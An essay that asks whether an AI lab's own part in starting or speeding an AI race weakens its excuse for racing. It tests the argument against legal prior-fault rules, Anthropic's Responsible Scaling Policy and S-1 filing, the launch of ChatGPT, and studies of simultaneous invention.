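# Whether one lab's part in an AI race that would have happened anyway weakens its excuse for racing

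## The race excuse and the reply that the race would have happened anyway

The race excuse is the claim that an AI lab may be excused for taking dangerous risks because its rivals left it no reasonable alternative. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable AI systems. Some of their leaders say openly that the technology could end in catastrophe, but they keep building it and give competition as one of their main reasons.

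A lab takes a risk that it admits is serious, and justifies it by saying that rivals would go ahead even if it held back. A critic objects that the lab helped create this competition by hiring researchers, raising money and releasing products that others hurried to match. The lab replies that the race would have happened without it.

If this last answer, the "anyway" reply, succeeds, then other people created the lab's predicament, and the lab can use it as an excuse just as anyone else could. Otherwise, the lab is trying to excuse itself by citing a problem it created.

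The plea has two versions. In the own-interest plea, the lab says that it would have been ruined if it had not raced. In the third-party plea, it says that a less careful rival would have won and everyone would be worse off.

### Excuses, emergencies and causes

Lawyers and philosophers distinguish justifications from excuses. Someone with a justification did the right thing in the circumstances, or at least a permissible one, like a driver who swerves across a neighbour's flower bed to avoid hitting a child. Someone with an excuse did the wrong thing but does not deserve the usual blame, like a guest who takes home another person's coat because it looks exactly like her own.

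Duress and necessity are the established pleas closest to the race excuse. In duress, another person's threat leaves someone no reasonable alternative, as when a cashier empties the till because a robber is pointing a gun at her. In necessity, circumstances force a choice between breaking a rule and letting something worse happen, as when a hiker in a blizzard breaks into a locked cabin. Lawyers commonly class duress as an excuse and necessity as a justification, though legal systems differ.

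The own-interest plea only partly resembles duress, because a competitor who builds a better product is not threatening anyone to make them do wrong. The third-party plea is closer to necessity. Taken literally, it is more than an excuse, because a lab that says the world would be worse off had it held back is saying that it did the right thing. "Race excuse" is a loose name for both pleas.

Prior fault is earlier blameworthy conduct that put a party in the predicament it now offers as an excuse. A driver who skipped every brake service for five years cannot escape blame by saying that the brakes failed. Rules differ on whether prior fault removes all or only part of the excuse, and on how closely the earlier conduct must be linked to the later predicament.

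The "anyway" reply can rest on either of two patterns of causation. In overdetermination, an outcome has more causes than it needed, so removing any one of them would not have prevented it. If two campers drop lit matches in the same dry grass, for example, either match alone would have burned the field. In pre-emption, one cause produces the outcome before a substitute can, as when a guest takes the last slice of cake while another guest is reaching for it. A lab may mean that enough others were already racing, or that someone else would have taken its place, and evidence for one of these claims need not support the other.

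### The plea in Anthropic's documents

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a useful example because it has written down both the danger and its reasons for continuing despite it. On the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing a company makes before it first sells shares to the American public, Anthropic gives its purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that the company also warns investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, pointed to a passage that ties the danger to competition. In it, Anthropic states that its success depends largely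 on having the best models, and that their capabilities may advance faster than it can develop safety measures for them.

Anthropic makes the race excuse in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks first issued in September 2023. Under the older versions, Anthropic promised to reduce the risks of its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did, and not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. It dropped that unconditional promise in version 3.0, in February 2026.

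Anthropic (2026) explained at the time that tests of dangerous capabilities had given ambiguous results, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that one company might be unable to put the strictest safeguards in place alone. As an illustration, it cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which rated security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible". This is mostly an argument about what a single company can do. The argument about what rivals would do if it stopped is in the policy itself.

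Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July and appears to be the latest version as of early December. In its introduction, Anthropic argues that the world could become less safe if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others went on training and deploying systems without strong protections. In Anthropic's view, the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit. The argument appeals to harm to third parties and doesn't mention lost revenue.

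Anthropic adds that the situation "has not yet arisen", though it thinks it likely enough to prepare for. So in July 2026 the company had loosened its commitments in expectation of a situation where a pause of this kind would make the world less safe, without claiming that one already had. A cashier who empties the till because a robber may come next week cannot plead duress. Anthropic could fairly answer that a policy is a plan rather than an act, and that sensible organisations plan for emergencies. But then it cannot plead duress until the emergency arises, and a lab that foresees its predicament years ahead can also be asked what it did in the meantime to avoid it.

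The policy also sets rules for an argument close to the "anyway" reply, which Anthropic calls marginal risk analysis. The argument is that Anthropic's own systems add relatively little risk, given the risks that other AI systems "unavoidably" pose. If Anthropic judges the industry-wide risk to be high and justifies going ahead partly on this ground, it must publish a comparison with its competitors, the benefits of continuing and the steps it took to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of financially disinterested trustees, must both approve the report. Anthropic also promises to admit when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if its marginal share is small. These rules limit the use of a convenient argument, but "unavoidably" may still be the wrong word, since some of the risk from rival systems may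 exist because rivals are trying to keep up with Anthropic.

Appendix A lists the commitments that depend on competitors. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, which are those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. If Anthropic has or is about to have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their standard and delay as needed to do so. If a competitor adopts a markedly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up but does not promise to delay.

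The list leaves out a close race against careless rivals, which is the case in which a lab would use the race excuse. Anthropic doesn't promise to delay in that case. It does write that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix does not cover. It had also clarified in April 2026 that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, but that is much weaker than a commitment to pause.

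The promise to delay when in the lead may also be hard to trigger. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic amended its S-1 on 10 November to say it had met the automation threshold, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier it had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model did not meet the threshold. So the capability condition may be nearly met. The other condition, clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, looks unlikely to be met soon. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei himself describes the leading American companies as rarely more than a few months apart.

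The writer Zvi Mowshowitz went through the S-1 in detail in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). He concluded that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators, outside inspectors with access like that of employees, but would slow the pace of development only together with the rest of the industry. He also found an appeal to self-interest in the filing. On his reading, the core business plan is to have AI systems improve their successors, and Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this.

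A month later Anthropic did slow down somewhat, on its own. Lotz reported on 30 November that it had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and to improve its alignment. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models. It is too early to tell how much this will hurt the company. But a lab that can choose to stop for six weeks has some freedom to slow down, so it can now claim to have no reasonable alternative only when the pause in question is longer.

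### The critic's objection and the lab's answer

Critics make two objections to the race excuse, and only one involves prior fault. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay that announced the delay, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build it first, its benefits are great, and he believes it can be built safely. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, disagreed. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to buy time and show China that the United States is serious, then try hard for an international agreement. He would resume slowly, and only if China seemed determined to race regardless. If Lifland is right, there was a reasonable alternative all along, and the excuse fails regardless of prior fault.

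The prior-fault objection can grant that the lab is now in a corner, because it concerns how the lab got there. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argued that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to pull its rivals towards better safety practices, and that this induces them both to copy the practices and to race. Amodei concedes part of this, writing that a leading company can pull others upward with more force, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, made the blunter point in September that the company warning about a race to the bottom was then winning the race, and that nothing about AI's future is inevitable.

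One lab's excuse can also strengthen another's, because a lab that responds to competitive pressure can add to the pressure on others. When Anthropic loosened its policy, GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* raised the worry that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, although it concluded that honesty about constraints was, on balance, better than promises nobody would keep.

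The "anyway" reply predates most of the companies that now rely on it. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that humanity could almost definitely not be stopped from developing AI. If it was "going to happen anyway", he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested that Y Combinator start a "Manhattan Project for AI", structured as a nonprofit so that the technology would belong to the world. OpenAI launched that December, with Altman and Musk as its co-chairs.

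Altman was giving a reason to enter, before there was any conduct to defend. He thought the development of AI was inevitable, but that does not mean a race to develop it was. If Google had continued with few serious rivals, the world might have got advanced AI from one company working at its own speed. A lab whose entry turned solitary work into a race (a starter) cannot prove that the race was inevitable by arguing that the technology was. A lab that entered when a race was already under way (a joiner) has an easier case.

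Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives the argument a geopolitical form, saying that not building the technology deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". In the November essay, however, he describes a more ambitious founding idea, that Anthropic could reduce the overall risk from AI compared with a world in which it did not exist. This is hard to reconcile with the excuse that one lab more or less changes nothing. The two are compatible if the lab changes how safely everyone builds but not how fast, but Amodei has conceded that being ahead speeds up the field. He therefore needs the gain in safety to outweigh the acceleration, and the inevitability of the race is not enough to show that it does.

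### Two claims in one reply

"It would have happened anyway" conflates two claims, that the lab did not cause the race and that its staying out would have achieved nothing. The first is about what actually happened, including whose money, staff and products drew the others in, while the second is about what would have happened if the lab had never opened.

The example of the campers shows that one claim can be true without the other. If one camper had kept his match in his pocket, the field would still have burned, so his restraint would have achieved nothing. That doesn't mean he had no part in the fire. If it did, the same would be true of the other camper, and nobody would have caused the fire. The reverse is also possible. A lab that joined late may have done nothing to start the race, yet if respected researchers there had publicly refused to take part, they might have persuaded a government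 to step in.

A lab can infer that it did not cause the race from the claim that the race would have happened anyway only if it relies on the but-for test, which counts something as a cause only if the outcome would not have occurred without it. Without that test, the lab has to argue for each claim separately.

Even with the test, much depends on how one describes the outcome. Suppose a lab's entry brought the race forward by two years. The lab can truthfully say that a race would have happened without it, but not that staying out would have achieved nothing, because staying out would have delayed the race by two years.

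## What each prior-fault rule asks the entrant to have caused

Proof that the race would have happened anyway helps a lab only if the prior-fault rule denies the excuse to those who caused the race. Suppose a man hears about a riot on the radio, goes to film it, and later says he had to smash a shop window to escape the crowd. He keeps his excuse if the rule denies it only to people who caused the riot. But if the rule denies it to anyone who chose to be there, he loses it, even if he can prove that the riot would have gone ahead without him.

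Lawmakers have not written a prior-fault rule for AI races, but they have written many for other emergencies, most of which are one of three types. Under a creation rule, a party loses its excuse if it caused the emergency. Under a contribution rule, it loses the excuse if it helped cause the emergency. Under an exposure rule, it loses the excuse if it exposed itself to the emergency, regardless of who caused it.

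None of these rules applies directly to the race excuse. The Crown Prosecution Service, in *Defences* (2018), tells prosecutors in England and Wales that every case recognising duress has involved a threat of death or serious injury, and a company that fears losing market share faces neither. But the people who drafted the rules had to decide what link between someone's earlier conduct and a later emergency should take away that person's excuse, and anyone who judges a lab has to make the same decision.

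In *Prior fault and contrived criminal defences*, Jahangir, Child and Crombag distinguish the time of the alleged crime, when the defendant needs the defence, from an earlier time, when the defendant may have done something to undermine it. For a lab, the later time might be when it releases a model that it admits is dangerous, and the earlier time when it entered the race.

Jahangir and her co-authors found that English law treats a defendant's earlier conduct differently in different defences. A killer who pleads loss of control, which reduces murder to manslaughter, can lose the plea for having incited the victim, but only if he did it to get an excuse for violence. Someone who pleads duress can lose the plea just for associating with criminals. Insanity has no explicit prior-fault rule. They complain that the courts settled the rule for duress without looking at the others, so the differences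 in wording may not all be deliberate.

### Bringing the emergency about

The American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code* (1985) contains a clear creation rule. The Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics, adopted the Code in 1962 as a model for American states. Section 3.02 gives a defence to someone who breaks the law to avoid a greater harm "to himself or to another". He can lose the defence if he was reckless or negligent in "bringing about the situation" that forced the choice on him.

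Someone who recklessly brought the situation about loses the defence only for crimes that require no more than recklessness, and someone who did so negligently loses it only for crimes that require no more than negligence. For example, a farmer recklessly burns stubble on a windy day, and the fire spreads towards a village. He stops it by deliberately burning a strip of his neighbour's wheat. He can still argue that he chose the lesser evil if he is charged with a crime that requires intent, but not if recklessness is enough for the crime. This seems a sensible compromise, because a rule that took away the whole defence would give him a reason to let the village burn.

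The compromise would help an AI lab less than it helps the farmer. A lab that releases a dangerous model does not intend a catastrophe, so the natural accusation against it is recklessness. The *Model Penal Code*, as excerpted by the UMKC School of Law, defines recklessness as the conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Against that accusation, a lab that had recklessly brought about the race would have no defence under section 3.02. The lab therefore has a strong reason to argue that it did not bring about the race at all.

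The Code makes this argument easy because its general definition of a cause, in section 2.03, starts from the but-for test. That definition is about results that form part of a crime, such as a death, and the drafters did not state that it also governs the words "bringing about" in section 3.02. If a court applied it there, a lab that proved the race would have existed without its part would not count as having brought the race about. Other tests of causation can give a different answer when an outcome had more causes than it needed.

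Few American courts could decide this. Hawaii's *Choice of evils* statute copies the Code's prior-fault rule almost word for word, and Maine's *Competing Harms* statute has a similar rule about "bringing about the circumstances". But Hoffheimer found in *Codifying Necessity* that the federal government and most states have refused to enact any general defence of this kind, and that almost no jurisdiction follows the Code's version. That version is better evidence of what careful drafters thought fair than of what American courts do.

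An even stricter creation rule covers water pollution in New York. Under *N.Y. Environmental Conservation Law Section 71-1935* (Public.Law, 2014), a polluter escapes liability if the violation resulted from a war, strike, riot or other catastrophe, unless the polluter's own negligence or wilful misconduct was "the proximate cause" of that catastrophe. Read literally, the rule lets a company that only contributed to the catastrophe keep its excuse.

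The International Law Commission, the United Nations body that works to codify international law, used looser wording in its 2001 articles on when states are responsible for breaking their obligations. Article 23 covers force majeure, where an irresistible force or unforeseen event makes compliance impossible, as when a storm blows a military aircraft into foreign airspace. Article 24 covers distress, where an official such as a ship's captain has no other reasonable way to save his own life or the lives of people in his care. A state loses either plea if the situation is "due, either alone or in combination with other factors", to its own conduct.

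The words "in combination" matter for the "anyway" reply because they mean a state cannot escape the rule just by pointing to other causes. By the same logic, a lab could not escape it just by pointing to four other labs. But according to the Commission's commentary, contributing to the situation is not enough to lose the plea of force majeure. The situation must be "due" to the state, and the state's role must be substantial. A state that contributed unwittingly and in good faith can keep the plea.

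The Commission explained its rule on distress by saying that states that plead it have often contributed to the situation, if only indirectly, but that saving lives should come first. Suppose a captain has let his engine deteriorate and then needs to shelter from a storm in a harbour that is closed to him. If any contribution at all ruled out the plea, he would have a reason to stay at sea with his crew.

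### Helping to bring it about

The Commission chose a stricter rule for necessity because it thought this plea needed narrower limits than force majeure or distress. Article 25 allows a state to break an obligation if this is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril, but not if the state "has contributed to the situation of necessity". The Commission was concerned about abuse, and its commentary mentions Germany's occupation of Luxembourg and Belgium in 1914, which the German chancellor defended with the saying that necessity knows no law.

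The two wordings differ less than they seem to. According to the commentary, a state's contribution under Article 25 must be "sufficiently substantial and not merely incidental or peripheral", and its role under Article 23 must also be substantial. But a state that contributed substantially to a crisis caused mainly by others could plausibly deny that the crisis was "due" to it, though not that it had contributed.

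Sloane (2012), in *On the Use and Abuse of Necessity*, doubts that Article 25 ever stated settled law. He points out that when the International Court of Justice called necessity part of customary law in 1997, it cited only the Commission's draft, and the Commission then cited the Court. Tribunals have still applied the article, and have had to decide how much contribution is substantial.

New York's general necessity defence is harder to classify. Section 35.05 of its Penal Law, which the New York State Senate publishes as *Justification; generally* (2014), requires the emergency to have been "occasioned or developed through no fault of the actor". A court could read this as a creation rule, on the view that an emergency arises through someone's fault only if the fault produced it. But an emergency develops after it has begun, so the word "developed" suggests that someone who culpably made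 an existing emergency worse also loses the defence. The section also has no threshold like the Commission's "substantial". For a lab that joined late and sped up the race, this may be the strictest of the creation and contribution rules, provided that joining was a fault.

Under a contribution rule, a lab can prove that the race would have happened without it and still be at fault for helping to shape it. To keep its excuse, the lab must also show that its contribution was small or that it was blameless.

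### Getting in the way of it

The Model Penal Code has a different rule for duress. Under section 2.09, a person who recklessly "placed himself in a situation" where duress was probable loses the defence for all crimes, even those that require intent. If he was merely negligent, he loses it only for crimes that require no more than negligence.

The same drafters wrote "bringing about the situation" for the choice between two evils and "placed himself in a situation" for duress. They may have been describing how people usually get into each kind of trouble. Duress comes from another person's threats. Someone threatened by a gangster has seldom caused him to become one, but has often had a say in whether to work for him, so a rule against creating the threat would apply to hardly anyone.

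English law goes further, as the House of Lords showed in *R v Hasan (Aytach)* (2005). Hasan had worked as a driver and minder for Claire Taeger, who ran an escort agency. He said that in the summer of 1999 she became involved with Frank Sullivan, who had a reputation as a violent drug dealer. By his account, he quarrelled with them and stopped working for her that autumn, though she continued to rent a flat from him. In January 2000 he forced his way into a house with a knife and tried to steal the contents of a safe. In his defence, he said that Sullivan had boasted to him of three recent murders and had threatened to harm him and his family if he refused.

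The trial judge told the jury to reject the defence of duress if Hasan had voluntarily put himself in a position where he knew he was likely to face threats. The jury convicted him. According to e-lawresources' summary of *R v Hasan*, the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction, partly because the judge had not asked whether Hasan foresaw pressure to commit the type of crime he was charged with. The House of Lords restored the conviction. Lord Bingham held that duress is not open to a person who "voluntarily becomes or remains associated with others engaged in criminal activity" when he knows, or ought to know, that they may use compulsion on him, even if he does not foresee what they will make him do.

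Hasan had not made Sullivan violent. If Hasan had never met Taeger, Sullivan would presumably have been just as dangerous, and he might have sent someone else to the house. Hasan may have contributed something, since he said he had mentioned the safe to Taeger while Sullivan was in the room. That would matter under a contribution rule, but Lord Bingham's test is whether Hasan kept dangerous company, so none of this is relevant to it.

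The "anyway" reply therefore fails against an exposure rule. Nearly every gang would have existed without its newest recruit, so if the reply worked, almost every recruit could use it and the rule would have almost no effect.

The reply can even hurt the party that makes it, because an exposure rule depends on what the party knew or should have known about the danger. A lab that says at its founding that a race is coming whatever it does has admitted that it knew the danger when it entered. Its founders will find it harder to claim later that the pressure surprised them, especially if they predicted the race confidently.

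The word "remains" widens the rule. Hasan took the job before Sullivan appeared, when it may not have exposed him to any such threat. By analogy, the rule would also cover a lab that opened when it had no serious rivals and stayed on after the race began. The Crown Prosecution Service quotes an older decision from Northern Ireland, *R v Fitzpatrick* (1977), which held that someone who joins an illegal organisation cannot plead duress even for his "continued but unwilling association" with it. The equivalent plea from a lab would be that it wants to leave the race but now has investors and employees to consider.

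An obvious weakness of the analogy is that Lord Bingham justified his rule by the need to discourage people from associating with known criminals, whereas starting an AI company is lawful. The rule is controversial even when applied to criminals. Baroness Hale wanted a narrower version, and Jahangir and her co-authors cite further criticism.

A narrower version might resemble the test in an earlier case, *Regina v Shepherd* (1987). A man had joined a gang of shoplifters and then pleaded that one of them, P, had threatened him. The Court of Appeal held that the jury should have considered whether he had "taken the risk of P's violence simply by joining". Shoplifters are not always violent, so he might not have. A lab that joins a race more clearly takes the risk of being caught up in it, so the narrower version would probably not help it much.

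The International Law Commission's Article 23(2)(b) resembles an exposure rule but depends on promises. A state cannot plead force majeure if it "has assumed the risk of that situation occurring". This applies only if the state accepted the risk unequivocally and towards those to whom it owes the obligation. Anthropic's unconditional promise about the risks of its own models, which it dropped in February 2026, came close to accepting the risk that other developers would be careless. Under such a rule, Anthropic could hardly have used the race as an excuse while that promise stood, regardless of who caused the race.

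### A fifth lab joins a race of four

When a lab cites "the race" as an excuse, it can mean at least three things: the existence of a race, its speed and danger, or the pressure it puts on that lab. The lab's entry can affect these to very different degrees.

Suppose four labs are racing. They all think it prudent to test a new model for twelve weeks before release, but competition has cut this to nine. Then a fifth lab enters, and the extra competition cuts testing to eight weeks at all five labs. A critic asks the fifth lab why it tests for four weeks less than it thinks prudent, and it replies that it could not hold back while its rivals went ahead.

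| | If the fifth lab stays out | If the fifth lab enters |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a race? | Yes | Yes |
| Testing before each release | 9 weeks | 8 weeks |
| Is the fifth lab under pressure to cut its testing? | No | Yes |

The race would have existed without the fifth lab. The lab's entry was partly responsible for the pace, since three of the four missing weeks were already gone and its entry removed the last one. Its own exposure to the race resulted entirely from entering, because a company that never enters has no models to test and no rivals to keep up with.

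Under a creation rule, the result depends on how the critic describes the emergency. If the emergency is that a race exists, the fifth lab did not cause it and keeps its plea. But the lab's actual complaint is that its rivals test for only eight weeks, and without it they would have tested for nine. Even on the but-for test, it caused the loss of that week. The fair result under a creation rule is probably that the lab can plead the race for three of the four weeks, but not for the one it caused to be lost.

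The fifth lab might object that the emergency is a single thing, a race too fast for safety, and that nine weeks was already too fast. This has some force, since a swimmer drowning in three metres of water isn't much worse off in four. But testing is different if each extra week catches more faults. The more the danger grows with the speed of the race, the less the lab can rely on the race having already been dangerous.

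Under a contribution rule, the question is whether one week in four is substantial. The International Law Commission gives no number. A quarter of the shortfall is hard to call incidental or peripheral, so the fifth lab would probably lose its plea under Article 25, and it would certainly have trouble with the word "developed" in New York's statute. If its entry had cut the others' testing by an hour instead of a week, it would have a good case under Article 25 because its contribution would be small. The fact that a race would have existed anyway does not settle the matter.

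Under an exposure rule, the fifth lab has no excuse for any of the four weeks. It was free to stay out of the race and would have been under no pressure if it had. The other four labs would have kept racing, just as Sullivan would have kept dealing drugs.

Exposure rules are less harsh than they may seem, even though every new business exposes itself to competition. A baker who opens a fifth bakery on a street that already has four knows that prices will be tight, and nobody accepts tight prices as an excuse if he sells bread made with contaminated flour. The rules also apply only to some entrants. Under the Model Penal Code, the person must have been reckless or negligent in getting into the situation, and both require an unjustifiable risk. A lab that entered for good enough reasons can therefore argue that the risk was worth taking. That is a separate defence about whether joining was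 a fault, and it does not depend on what would have happened anyway.

### When the emergency is the world's

So far the fifth lab has pleaded its own interest, that it would fall behind and fail. It has a better answer if it makes the third-party plea, that a careless rival might win the race and everyone would suffer. This danger existed before the fifth lab opened, so the lab can say that it makes no sense to accuse it of exposing itself to a danger that everyone already faced.

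Suppose a doctor also hears about the riot on the radio, goes to treat the injured, and breaks into a pharmacy for bandages. She chose to be there as freely as the cameraman did, and the riot would have happened without her too, yet nobody would hold her choice against her. Her excuse is that other people were hurt, which would have happened wherever she was, whereas the cameraman's excuse is that he was in danger, which he would have avoided by staying home.

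The Model Penal Code allows this answer. It puts the exposure rule in its section on duress and the creation rule in its section on choosing between evils. Under the American Law Institute's explanatory note to section 2.09, the two defences are independent, so a person who loses one can still use the other. The own-interest plea is closer to duress, and the third-party plea is a choice between evils. A lab could fail with the own-interest plea because it chose to enter, and still succeed with the third-party plea because it did not cause the danger to the world.

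Fearing for someone else isn't enough to take the lab outside an exposure rule, though. Hasan said that he feared for his family, and the Code's section on duress also covers threats against "the person of another". An exposure rule can still apply, because Hasan's family was in danger only through his dealings with Sullivan. The useful test is therefore whether the third parties would have been in danger if the person pleading the excuse had stayed away. Hasan's family would not have been, but in the example the world would still have been in danger, because four labs were already cutting their testing.

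So the third-party plea still works under exposure rules, partly because of the "anyway" reply, but it is harder to sustain under contribution rules. Under Article 25, the essential interest at stake can belong to the international community as a whole. The Commission's commentary describes how Russia banned sealing in an area of the high seas in 1893 because unrestricted hunting threatened to exterminate the fur seals there. A state making such a plea must still not have contributed to the emergency, and the article makes no exception for good intentions. New York's defence also covers a "public or private injury" and requires the actor to be free of fault in both cases.

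A good reason to hold a third-party plea to this standard is that the lab helped create the danger it cites. When the fifth lab entered, testing fell by a week at all five labs, which made everyone who might suffer from an unsafe model a little less safe. The lab now cites the danger to those people as its reason for imposing another risk on them. It is like a doctor who handed out bottles to rioters on her way to treat the injured. She should still treat them, and she may need the bandages, but she cannot claim that she had no part in their injuries.

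Similarly, the farmer should burn the strip of wheat, because saving the village matters more than who started the fire, but he is still to blame for lighting the stubble on a windy day. A lab whose third-party plea succeeds may show that releasing its model was the best choice left, but it would still have to answer for whatever it did to leave so few choices.

Some third-party pleas are also partly about the lab itself. Anthropic's argument against pausing alone, for example, appeals both to the danger from careless developers and to the loss of responsible developers' safety research. The danger from careless developers might well have existed without Anthropic, so an exposure rule does not defeat that part of the argument.

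The loss of safety research is less clear. If Anthropic had never opened, its researchers might have done the same work at universities or other labs, where Anthropic's commercial failure could not have stopped it. In that case, the research is at risk partly because Anthropic gathered the researchers in a company that has to keep up, and the world's position is more like that of Hasan's family. But if nobody else would have funded the research, the world would have lacked it without Anthropic, and Anthropic has a stronger claim to protect it.

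## Checking whether the AI race would have happened without a given lab

Nobody can observe what Anthropic's researchers would have done if the company had never opened. The reply that the race would have happened anyway is also a claim about a history that did not happen. In the example of the fifth lab, the other four would have raced without it by assumption, but a real lab has to give evidence that its rivals would have done so.

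### Taking one lab out of history

Anyone testing whether the race would have happened without a given lab has to decide whether to imagine removing the company, its founders or one of its products. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, so if they had never started Anthropic, they might have stayed at OpenAI and sped up its work. If they had left AI altogether, OpenAI would have lost them but would not have had Anthropic as a rival. If Anthropic had existed but skipped one release, perhaps little would have changed.

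If a critic objects to a lab's founding, the fair comparison is with whatever its founders would most likely have done instead. If the critic objects to a release, the fair comparison is with the same lab without that release. A lab can't answer an objection to its founding by showing that one of its products made no difference.

To check whether the race would have happened without a given lab, we keep everything before that lab's decision to race as it was, including the chips, the published research and the investors' money. We then have to work out again what would have followed, because the rivals may have been responding to the lab. The easiest mistake is for the lab to cite its rivals' actual release dates as proof that they would have raced just as fast without it, since this assumes that none of them was reacting to it.

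The economic historian Robert Fogel faced a similar problem in *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964), which estimated what railways had been worth to the United States by 1890. He assumed that without railways, Americans would have dug more canals and improved their roads, rather than leaving many farms with no way to reach their markets. He found that the railways' advantage in carrying farm products was worth only a few per cent of national income. Allowing for adaptation lowered his estimate of the railways' importance, but it could lower or raise an estimate of an AI lab's importance, because rivals might hurry to fill the gap left by a missing lab, or they might relax.

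The result should be the number of months by which the race would have been delayed without the lab, because the lab has a much better case if the delay is two weeks than if it is fifteen years.

Any estimate of how much later the race would have started without the lab will be uncertain, and the most likely delay can be much shorter than the average. Suppose there was a 50% chance of a 4-month delay, a 30% chance of 12 months and a 20% chance of 36 months. The lab can truthfully say that the race would probably have started within a year anyway. But the average delay is 0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 12 + 0.2 × 36 = 12.8 months, more than three times the most likely delay. An average can't include any chance that the race would never have started, so the lab should state that chance separately.

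### ChatGPT and the chatbot Google had not launched

OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 is a good test case because a rival was close behind. The New York Times reported at the time that Google's management had declared a "code red" and that its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had redirected several teams to speed up AI development. Google introduced its own chatbot, Bard, in March 2023, according to City AM's *Google boss Pichai admits OpenAI won the first round*.

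Pichai discussed the episode in October 2025 at Dreamforce, Salesforce's annual conference. He said that "in a different world" Google would probably have launched its chatbot "maybe a few months down the line", according to NDTV's *We Were Working On Chatbot Too*. Google already had an internal chatbot, which had become famous because a Google engineer thought it was sentient. Pichai said it still had many problems and people would not have been happy if Google had released it.

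If he is right, this looks like pre-emption with a short delay. Google was already moving towards releasing a chatbot when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Without ChatGPT, a major technology company would still have released a chatbot some time in 2023.

Pichai had an interest in saying this. His host, Salesforce's Marc Benioff, had just reminded the audience that Google was the absolute leader in AI until a little company in San Francisco overtook it. A chief executive is less embarrassed to have been careful and nearly ready than to have missed the opportunity. But Pichai had no obvious reason to help OpenAI excuse itself, and nobody doubts that the internal chatbot existed, though the date is doubtful.

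Google released Bard less than four months after ChatGPT came out, and it reassigned teams to do so. It would have taken longer without the code red, unless the code red saved no time. "A few months" is therefore probably a little optimistic, and a year would not be surprising.

Releasing a chatbot does not necessarily start a race. Meta opened its chatbot BlenderBot 3 to the American public in August 2022, and it did not alarm Google as ChatGPT later did when huge numbers of people wanted to use it. Pichai said that ChatGPT's launch excited him because he knew "the window had shifted", which suggests that OpenAI had made the public more willing to accept a flawed chatbot. He also said that Google faced a greater reputational risk than OpenAI did. So without ChatGPT, Google might have waited for a better chatbot or released one more cautiously, and either would have put less pressure on everyone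 else.

So OpenAI has a fairly good argument that something like ChatGPT was only months away, but a weaker argument that the race was also months away. Both arguments are only about the release of ChatGPT. If the critic objects to the founding of OpenAI, we have to compare what happened with a world without seven years of OpenAI's work, including GPT-3, the 2020 model that showed how much a language model could gain from size alone. The delay would then probably be longer, and we can't use Pichai's remark to estimate it.

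### Inventions that several people make at once

A lab that wants to show it was replaceable can also appeal to the history of invention. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and for Elisha Gray both brought papers describing a telephone to the US Patent Office. If Bell had given up the year before, the telephone would have arrived only slightly later.

The sociologist Robert K. Merton based a general theory on such coincidences in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961). He argued that it is normal for several people to make a discovery independently. He thought that many discoveries that seem to have had only one author were also being pursued by others, who stopped when they heard that someone had beaten them. That may well be true, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because even a discovery with one known author can count as evidence for it.

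Merton and Elinor Barber studied 264 multiple discoveries. In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), the historian of science Derek de Solla Price showed that chance alone could produce nearly the same pattern. He imagined a thousand blindfolded men who each reach for one of a thousand apples on a tree. Some apples get several hands, some get one and some get none. The share of apples with exactly *k* hands is close to the Poisson distribution, e^(−m) × m^k / k!, where *m* is the average number of hands per apple, in this case 1.

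| People who made the discovery, or hands on the apple | Merton's cases | Price's apples |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not counted | 368 |
| 1 | Not counted | 368 |
| 2 | 179 | 184 |
| 3 | 51 | 61 |
| 4 | 17 | 15 |

The formula closely matches Merton's data, though he found more cases with five or more discoverers than it predicts. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton later found that the same kind of distribution fitted a larger collection of cases.

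Price's orchard supports inevitability less than Merton's list does. More than a third of the apples stay on the tree. When a man is holding an apple, the chance that someone else is also holding it is 1 − e^(−1), or about 63%, so he is replaceable more often than not. With an average of three other men holding each apple, the chance rises to 95%.

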